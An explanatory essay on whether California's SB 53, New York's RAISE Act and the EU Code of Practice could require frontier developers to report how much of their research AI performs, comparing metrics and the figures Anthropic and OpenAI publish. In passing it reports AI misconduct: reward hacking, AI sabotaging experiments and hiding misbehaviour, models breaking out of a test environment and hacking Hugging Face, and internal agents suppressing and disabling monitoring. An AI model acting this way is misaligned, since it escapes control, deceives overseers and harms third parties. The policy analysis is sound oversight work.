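# Could frontier AI transparency laws require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI?

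## The three instruments and the case for reporting AI's share of research

AI research automation means using AI systems to do parts of the work of building better ones, from writing the code for an experiment to choosing which experiment to run. The companies that train the most capable models pursue it openly, and some publish figures on how much of their code or research AI already handles. They choose for themselves what to count and when to publish.

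Three instruments now set out what such companies must tell the public or the authorities about the risks of their models: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A developer's AI share of research work is the proportion of its AI research and development that AI systems carry out, under a stated definition of the work and of "carry out". It is not obvious whether any of the three requires developers to report this figure, because the rules concern risk and the figure describes how a company works.

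### The stages of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four stages. The first is coming up with ideas, such as a training technique that might raise performance or a question about why a model behaves oddly, and deciding which to test. AI can already do a little of this work. In one early experiment the paper cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, though choosing between two finished proposals is only a small part of research judgement.

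The next stage is designing the experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling the data for training or testing. Coding tools have spread furthest in this stage, and AI systems increasingly generate the data as well. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and researchers watch it for signs of failure and use rules of thumb to intervene when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems help with that. In the last stage, analysis, AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across runs, and the next ideas come from this work.

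Automation of this cycle ranges from a researcher using a model to suggest hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out the whole cycle. The cycle includes both safety and security research and research that makes models more capable, so a single percentage for a whole company could hide a large difference between the two kinds of research. As AI systems take over the coding, people spend more of their day checking that the experiments are sound, and anyone calculating AI's share has to decide whether that checking counts as research.

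### Why some people want the figure

One reason to report AI's share of research is that automation could speed up AI progress. If AI systems find software improvements that produce better AI systems, those systems can find further improvements. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock, as long as the company has the computing power to run them. Faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but also capabilities that help people build weapons of mass destruction.

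The order in which capabilities arrive matters too. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI forecasting matures before AI can give real help with biological or chemical weapons, automation could do some good by helping the authorities anticipate attacks. Safety research may lag because its success is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their own misbehaviour. Workers also need time to retrain, and governments under time pressure may adopt restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

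The other reason is oversight, which the paper defines as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap in two ways. It increases the need for oversight when AI systems produce more code and run more experiments per hour than people did, or when they introduce errors, for example through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It reduces the oversight the company achieves when fewer researchers are left to review the output, or when those who remain no longer know the code well enough to spot mistakes. In the extreme case, a handful of people would decide which dangerous capabilities to build, with few checks from inside or outside the company.

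The two state statutes address this second concern more directly than the first. Both include a model "evading the control" of its developer among the causes of the catastrophes they cover, and neither mentions the pace of progress as a risk in its own right.

There is a reasonable case that the speed-up will be modest. Experiments need chips, and adding researchers, human or AI, does not add chips. Companies also need time to fit new tools into the way they work. If AI systems instantly completed 80 per cent of the hours in a research project, people would still need the other 20 per cent, so the project would run at most five times as fast. It might hardly speed up if the team was already waiting for computing power. A high AI share of research could therefore produce only a small speed-up. Chan and colleagues themselves write that the empirical evidence for a self-feeding loop is limited,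 and say only that some speed-up seems plausible.

Automation could also narrow the oversight gap. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. They may eventually make fewer errors than people. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, although the paper acknowledges that they could equally spend it on making models more capable. The paper compares automating research to the move from assembly language to higher-level programming languages, when programmers gave up direct contact with the machine's instructions but could write more complex software that still did roughly what they intended.

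These doubts come from people who want more measurement, and a company that thinks the worry is overblown would no doubt state them more sharply. But they are doubts about what automation will do, and data would help settle them. A more awkward objection is that the AI share of research work may be the wrong thing to measure. A company where AI does most of the research under close review could be safer than one where AI does a tenth of it, if that tenth includes unsupervised decisions about what to train next. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together. Their candidates for reporting to governments include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subverted research, but not an overall AI share. They also propose that the reporting be confidential, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public, because some of these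 numbers are commercially sensitive and others would expose individual employees.

The paper warns that firms with strong benchmark scores will probably share them for marketing and recruitment, and may omit weak ones. If reporting AI's share of research were voluntary, companies would probably also publish a percentage that flatters their products and might withhold an embarrassing one.

### Who reports what to whom

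California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain listed kinds.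 Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large ones must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

New York's law now reads much like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a yearly independent audit. The amendments added California's definitions, framework and quarterly summaries. The New York State Senate's bill text limits the law to models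 that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The documents it requires go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to register. Under the department's guidance, internal-use summaries are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. It includes the independent audits that New York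 dropped, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The European instrument, the Code of Practice, is voluntary, unlike the law behind it, the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the act has imposed duties on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue.

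The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't sign have the same duties and must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. So if a reporting item appeared only in the Code and did not follow from the act itself, a company could avoid it by not signing. Signatories give a Model Report on each model's systemic risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties began on 2 August 2026.

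Whether the public would see a figure depends on which document contains it. The two state frameworks and transparency reports are public, so journalists, investors and competitors could read a percentage in one of them unless the developer redacted it as a trade secret. A developer that redacts must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full version for five years. The internal-use summaries are confidential. California restricts them to officials with a specific need to know and exempts them from its public records law. This was a late change. An analysis by the California Legislature lists, among the amendments to SB 53, the removal of risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. New York also exempts the summaries from freedom-of-information requests, although the exemption cites section 1421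 of the act while the duty to send them is in section 1422, probably because of an error in adapting California's text.

The agencies could still publish some of what they learn in aggregate form. California's yearly public report on the information it receives from developers covers only critical safety incidents. New York's, due from 2028, may also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other protected information. In Europe, the full Model Report stays with the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

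### Four questions for each instrument

In both states, a developer must produce a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company could use a new model for its own research for six months and owe no transparency report in that time. The duties on internal use would still apply, but they concern catastrophic risk, and neither statute defines internal use.

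A duty only to summarise existing assessments would not make a developer measure AI's share of its research, and a developer that has never measured it would have no figure to report. Several of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would require a company to build something new, such as software that sorts its computing use by research activity.

State agencies differ sharply in their power to add or standardise a figure for AI's share of research without new legislation. California's may write regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, while Cooley describes New York's rulemaking authority as broad. The power to define the figure may matter as much as the power to require it, because companies that count different things will report percentages that nobody can compare.

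A developer can be penalised for not reporting AI's share of its research only if the law requires it to report that figure. The state laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's own framework, but they excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, so they might not cover an inflated percentage in a press release. The state fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and New York's maximum for repeat violations is $3 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

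## Ways to express AI's share of research as a number

A law requiring developers to report AI's share of research would have to specify how to measure that share. In one quarter, a hypothetical developer might merge 1,000,000 lines of code into its shared codebase, 820,000 of them written by AI systems. It might also complete 4,000 research tasks, 1,000 of them led by AI systems, and spend $4.5 billion on research, including $3.6 billion on computing power. AI's share would be 82 per cent by lines of code, 25 per cent by tasks and, if spending on computing power is a fair proxy for the work AI does, 80 per cent by spending. Each figure is calculated correctly, so if the statute said only "the proportion of research carried out by AI", the company could defend reporting any of the three.

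Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for research automation, five of which come close to a share or could help calculate one. They rate each metric for feasibility (how easily a company could collect the data) and sensitivity (how much the data would reveal about the company or its staff).

### Hours, computing power and money

The most direct method is to record how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors each researcher's screen and uses an AI system to sort the activity into categories. Some categories cover ordinary research, such as designing experiments, reading papers and debugging code, and others cover working with AI systems, such as writing prompts and checking outputs. The company would report the mean and median percentage of time spent in each category and track them over time. Chan and colleagues would treat it as strong evidence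 of automation if researchers moved from doing the work themselves to directing AI.

The result, though, describes how people spend their time, not how much AI systems do. A researcher who spends 60 per cent of her week directing AI has not necessarily handed over 60 per cent of her work. The systems may have done ten times what she used to do alone, or they may have produced code that she threw away. The percentages can also shift because the company changed its priorities, and they leave out any thinking she does away from her computer. Chan and colleagues call the method moderately feasible. Somebody would have to build the software, and employees may not want it on their machines. But it is the only one of the five methods that would show how many hours people still spend reviewing AI output, which is probably the first number that anyone worried about oversight would want.

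Computing power is easier to count, because companies already track it closely to control costs and to reserve hardware months before a large training run. A report on the distribution of compute would divide a developer's computing operations among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference. Inference means running a finished model, and internal inference includes running the agents that the company's own staff use. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. If internal inference takes up a growing part of the total, AI systems are probably doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues would compare internal inference with the computing power used to serve customers, because if both double, the company may simply have grown.

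Several things could distort this measure. If agents became more efficient, they could do the same work with fewer operations, and their share of the total would fall even though the research had not changed. Customer demand and investor pressure can also shift computing power from one use to another, and two companies may label the same job differently. An agent that repeats failed attempts all night also counts for more than one that fixes the bug in a minute, because it uses more computing power. Most of the remaining work is sorting the uses of computing power. One program could label the jobs that staff submit to the company's computers, and another could label the logs of agents and chats. The obstacle is secrecy, since a competitor could learn from the breakdown how much computing power a developer has and how much research it gets from it. In 2024, many of the leading companies stopped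 disclosing how much computing power they used for pre-training, the first stage of training.

The money version is the simplest to state. The capital share of AI research spending is the percentage that goes on computing power:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending on compute, labour and everything else) × 100

For the invented developer that is 3.6 ÷ 4.5 × 100, or 80 per cent. The reasoning is that when machines take over people's work, spending moves from wages to machines. Any company that can file its accounts can produce the number, and the definitions of research in tax law would help make figures comparable between companies. The number shows roughly how a budget is divided without revealing any techniques.

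But a capital share of 80 per cent does not mean that AI did 80 per cent of the research. Training a large model was expensive before any model could write usable code, so a developer could have a high capital share with almost no automation. If the invented developer added a $1.5 billion training run, compute would make up $5.1 billion of its $6 billion in spending, and the capital share would rise to 85 per cent even though its researchers used AI exactly as before. More expensive chips or wasted compute would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which separates the cost of running agents from the cost of training. If the invented developer spent $400 million of its original $3.6 billion compute budget on agents for its own staff, those agents would account for about 9 per cent of research spending,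 which is a fourth possible measure of AI's share.

Wages can also make the capital share misleading. Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable until automation is nearly complete, because the few tasks that only people can do will limit overall progress. A company might therefore hire more researchers and pay them better, which could lower its capital share even during a rapid shift to AI.

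### Decisions and permissions

Measures based on hours, operations or dollars don't show who decides what to train next. Chan and colleagues therefore propose surveying staff each time the company makes a major research decision, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. Staff would tick boxes to show what AI did: offered the options that people chose from, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. They would then rate how crucial AI was and describe any checks on its work. A company could attach the form to the sign-off it already requires for such decisions.

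One could turn the answers into a share, such as the percentage of major decisions in which people adopted an AI recommendation largely unchanged. This share would be volatile, because if a company made ten such decisions in a quarter, a different outcome in just one would move it by ten percentage points. The answers are also subjective, researchers may prefer not to admit how much they relied on AI, and the survey does not record whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues think the data would be simple enough to collect once a company has settled which decisions are high-stakes and what counts as involvement. But settling that is hard, and the answers would expose the company's strategy.

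A developer could also report a permission list, which states the actions its AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs, releasing models and opening sensitive data, and what human approval each one requires, if any. Companies that use agents in research must already have decided most of this, so they would mainly need to write it down in one place and keep it up to date. The list contains no percentage. A regulator could learn from it that AI may start a training run without asking, but not how often it does. Exceptions may be common, and people may approve requests with little review. The list also wouldn't show how reliable a system is, though a very reliable one might deserve more freedom. A statement that AI cannot change production code on its own is fairly harmless to disclose, but a full list could show an intruder where the weak points are.

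The ratings for these five metrics, and for one more that Chan and colleagues recommend to governments, are as follows.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Among the four for governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Moderate | Low to moderate | No |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High | Yes |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate | Yes |
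| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
| AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | No |
| AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |

Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, hide its own misbehaviour or otherwise undermine real research. A count of them doesn't measure AI's share of research, and it will be too low if the systems are good at hiding, but it does indicate how closely people need to watch the systems. The choice of the four makes some sense because two of them have the highest sensitivity rating. Companies are unlikely to publish those two unasked, so a government would add most by offering a confidential channel. Chan and colleagues leave time allocation and permission lists to the companies, as a way to track their own oversight.

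Chan and colleagues also describe problems that no choice of metric would fix. Most of these metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. They may also change least when it matters most. If AI took over the last job holding back a research programme, such as setting its direction, progress could jump while the metrics barely changed. Companies might also collect the data in different ways, or understate their automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues would like outside organisations to gather some of it under a common protocol.

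### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish

Public statements often use lines of code as the unit, probably because they are easy to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it merged as of May 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that AI wrote 50 per cent of new code at Google. Chan and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of how widely programmers have adopted AI coding tools.

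These two numbers don't show that Anthropic had automated its research more than Google. They come from different dates, and "merged" code and "new" code may refer to different sets of code. Neither figure is limited to AI research, since Google's programmers also maintain search, maps and advertising, and Anthropic's also build the products it sells.

Even an accurate measure of the share of research code written by AI would become less useful as that share rose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps that haven't been sped up limit the overall gain. Once review limits the pace of research, AI's share of the code can keep rising with little effect on the research.

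On 17 September 2026, Anthropic came much closer to the figure a disclosure law would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. To measure the AI share, the company built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the fullest account of the scale. At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no part in the work. At AL3 it "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without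 a person.

By August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a figure of 1 per cent for March, so nearly all the growth came in the five months between March and August.

The same data give 26 per cent if one counts only the work AI leads, and over 90 per cent if one also counts the work it shares. The shared work alone (AL3) is over 64 per cent. The wording is also easy to get wrong. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, replaced "leads" with "drives" and added that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90 per cent of their work, which hides that the larger figure includes the smaller one.

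Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across developers. The method has two other problems. AI agents log everything they do, but much human research happens in conversation, so written records may overstate AI's share. The index could also change because Anthropic switched to a newer rating model. Rating a batch of old records again with the new model would show how much of the change came from the switch.

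The share also depends on whether tasks are weighted by size. Suppose each of the 1,000 tasks AI led at the invented developer would have taken a skilled person four hours, and each of the other 3,000 would have taken 16 hours. AI still led 25 per cent of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 4,000 of the 52,000 hours a person would have needed, or just under 8 per cent. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a law that copied the index would need to choose one.

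Anthropic also published figures that give context for the 26 per cent. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or upwards of 21,000. A separate system reviews records afterwards and sends people about 50 urgent cases a week. During one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI itself carried out. Soni explains that the company counted computing power that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so both figures are conservative. A single week cannot show a trend, but here a developer published part of its distribution of compute, as proportions without totals, even though Chan and colleagues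 rate that information as highly sensitive.

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had used a different measure, comparing agents' running time with human working time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday fixed at eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the human total. Agents' share of the combined hours works out at 76 per cent (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. The ratio amounts to about one agent running day and night for each person at work (3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours), and some of those hours go on failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace, which seems right.

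Usage also varies widely around the average. The median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and a narrower definition would change both the median and the 3.1. A capital share calculated at customer prices would probably be too high, because a developer presumably pays less to run its own model than it charges its customers.

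OpenAI then sorted the agents' output by type of work, using another Epoch AI classification that splits research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That small fraction offers limited reassurance, because AI could begin to set research priorities without changing the token count much. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for its replacement takes thousands of lines. The decision survey that Chan and colleagues propose would be more likely to detect this.

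Success rates come closer to measuring who did the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with no clear outcome. The rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. It is unclear whether an agent led a task if a researcher corrected it once. On Epoch AI's scale, such a task falls somewhere between AL3, which involves close direction, and AL4, which allows for supervision, so two companies with identical logs could honestly report different shares.

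OpenAI admits much of this. It calls its measurements preliminary and says that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, while measures closer to research progress are complex to develop and validate. It reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025.

Both companies say they will keep publishing, and OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This goes further than Chan and colleagues, who would send the most sensitive numbers to governments in confidence. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its metrics from inside the company. For now, each company decides what to measure, and OpenAI says it will change its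 approach as its methods improve. Changing methods is sensible in a research project, but it makes the figures hard to compare over time.

### Speed as an alternative to share

A share describes how a company divides its research work, but some of the people who want the figure care more about how quickly the models improve. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate that speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from about 1.3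 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. AP (2026) shortened this to twice as quickly as a year ago.

A speed-up can't easily be converted into a share, or a share into a speed-up. Claude led 26 per cent of the work. If it had finished that part instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have gone at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), which is near the bottom of METR's range. Claude's help at AL3 could account for much of the remaining speed-up, as could factors unrelated to AI doing research, such as more computing power. Earlier estimates were also lower. According to thezvi, the documentation for one of Anthropic's models had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more only six weeks before.

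Developers already use speed, or something like it, in their own safety rules. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, sets the threshold for research automation at fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's equivalent describes a model that would help each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with what they could do in 2024. Neither threshold includes a percentage of work done by AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought from her reading of the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had not yet said whether it had when the report appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, promised an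 analysis within weeks.

Requiring developers to report an estimate of speed has its own drawbacks. The estimate needs a baseline period, a way to score capabilities and a judgement about how much of the change to credit to AI. It also depends on unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration shows up only when one includes these models, which companies use internally.

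The METR assessment is also a small test of how sensitive this kind of information is. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. METR listed the types of evidence that it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others a roadmap. The public therefore got the headline number without most of the key evidence behind it. A developer facing a disclosure law might well offer to report on the same terms, and a regulator who could see the evidence would be in a much better position than the public to judge the number.

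### The invented developer, one quarter later

Suppose that over the next three months the invented developer comes to rely on AI far more for its research. AI now leads 2,000 of the 4,000 tasks, so its share by tasks doubles from 25 to 50 per cent. The company merges 1,050,000 lines of code, of which AI wrote 840,000, so the share by code falls from 82 to 80 per cent. The price of computing power also falls by a third, and the company pays $2.4 billion for the same amount as before. The other $900 million of its research budget is unchanged, so compute falls from 80 to 73 per cent of spending.

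If the legislature had chosen spending as the measure, the report would show AI's share falling, and lines of code would show a decline too small to notice. Only the count of tasks captures the change, but it depends on someone's judgement of what a task is and when AI has led it. An auditor could check the $2.4 billion against invoices, but would have to read a sample of the work records and rate them again to check the 2,000 tasks.

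## California's SB 53: risk from internal use and the summaries sent to the state

SB 53 does not mention AI research automation. Its closest provision requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. Developers use their own models heavily for research, so one could argue that the summary should include the share of research done by AI. Whether that argument works depends on what the act counts as a catastrophic risk and what a summary must contain.

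### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code, and section 22757.11(c) contains its definition of catastrophic risk. Beyond the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm. During the incident, a frontier model must also do at least one of the following:

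- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The act excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Section 22757.16 also excludes losses in share value. A sell-off of all software companies because AI had started to build its own successors would therefore not count, even if investors lost trillions of dollars.

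The definition covers the use of a model as well as its deployment, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before any customer has access to it. The definition also refers to "a frontier model" twice. The developer's use of a frontier model must contribute to the harm, and the incident must involve a frontier model, but the wording does not require the two to be the same. If a developer uses one model as a research agent to help build a second, and the second then helps someone make a biological weapon, the research use of the first could count as a contribution to the harm, though a court might find the connection too remote to be foreseeable.

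Faster progress or weaker oversight is a catastrophic risk under the act only if it makes an incident of this kind foreseeable. A company could let its review of AI-written code decline for years without creating a catastrophic risk under this definition, until the decline made it foreseeable that a model would escape control or attack someone on the scale the act describes. The act gives no probability for "foreseeable" or "material", so one developer could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as material while another dismissed it.

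### What developers must write about internal use

A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten topics, two of which concern internal use. Under section 22757.12(a)(4), the developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Under (a)(10), it must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The act doesn't define "extensively". Anthropic's use of 30,000 internal agents would presumably qualify, but a week-long trial of a new model by a dozen researchers might not.

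The developer decides how to do all of this. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter post about AI that helps to build AI, argues that policy relies mostly on faith in the leading companies. It cites the lack of safety standards for frontier models and of any testing requirement for systems engineered by other AI systems. SB 53 addresses a small part of this criticism by requiring a company that publishes a framework to follow it. But the criticism is fair about the framework's contents, since the act lists topics without setting a minimum standard for any of them.

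Companies' own rules mostly concern capabilities and safeguards, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for research automation. OpenAI also describes giving its flagship model, Astra, an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. This evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and OpenAI combines it with monitoring of everything the model does during a task, including its written reasoning. A regulator could learn from rules like these when a model may start work inside a company, but not how much of the research it then does.

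If a company chooses to include a threshold for research automation in the framework it publishes under SB 53, it must follow its own method for checking whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is probably the closest California law comes to making a developer measure research automation. A company may also keep voluntary policies outside this framework. Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* describes a Frontier Governance Framework in which OpenAI matches its safety practices to SB 53 and the EU Code. If OpenAI relies on that document to comply with the act, a promise made only in another policy or a blog post may not be enforceable as part of the framework.

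The act requires four kinds of document, and it is much more specific about some than others.

| Document | When it is due | Contents the act prescribes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The developer's approach to ten topics | The public, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | On release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Seven items, plus four summaries from large developers | The public, apart from redactions |
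| Internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | None | State officials with a need to know |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Four items | State officials, who may pass it on |

The seven items in a transparency report are basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A developer could truthfully list AI research as an intended use without saying how much research the model had already done. It can also give an unreleased model to an outside organisation without publishing a report, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An evaluator such as METR could therefore test a model for months before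 the developer had to publish a report on it.

The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives the internal-use risk summaries in confidence under section 22757.13(b) and (f). The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety. The lawyers' digest at the front of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mistakenly describes them as assessments of risk from "internet use", where the enacted sections have "internal use".

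The act requires the office to review the incident reports that developers send, but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries. The act also lets the Attorney General and the office forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't list the summaries. So even if a developer's summary included the share of its research done by AI, the legislators deciding whether to regulate research automation might never see it.

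### The argument that the act already requires the figure

One could argue that SB 53 already requires developers to report how much of their research AI does. The argument would be that using a model for research is internal use, that automated research can create a catastrophic risk, and that the developer has assessed that risk, so its summary of the assessment must include the figure.

The act never defines "internal use," but the ordinary meaning of the phrase includes research. A developer might still argue for a narrower meaning, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. A company could classify the tasks that an agent attempts during training as development, and count only the agent's work for staff as use. It could make a similar argument about models under test. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026)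 reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could claim that it was developing those models at the time, not using them.

The duty is also limited to the developer's own frontier models. It doesn't cover work that researchers do with a competitor's coding agent, or with a small in-house model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. AI's share of research work includes work done with all of these systems. Suppose AI now leads 2,000 of the invented developer's 4,000 research tasks, and 600 of those depend on a competitor's model. AI's share is 50 per cent, but the developer's own models account for only 1,400 tasks, or 35 per cent. If the act did require developers to report a percentage, it would probably be the 35 per cent.

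The claim that automated research can create a catastrophic risk is stronger. A research agent may be able to change code, start training runs and reach other computers, and no person directed the July cyberattack. Reports of the attack don't describe harm close to the act's thresholds, but a risk assessment is supposed to consider what could happen next time. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. The framework has to cover exactly this risk. A developer might reply that its safeguards make a catastrophe too unlikely to be material, but it would need an assessment to support that.

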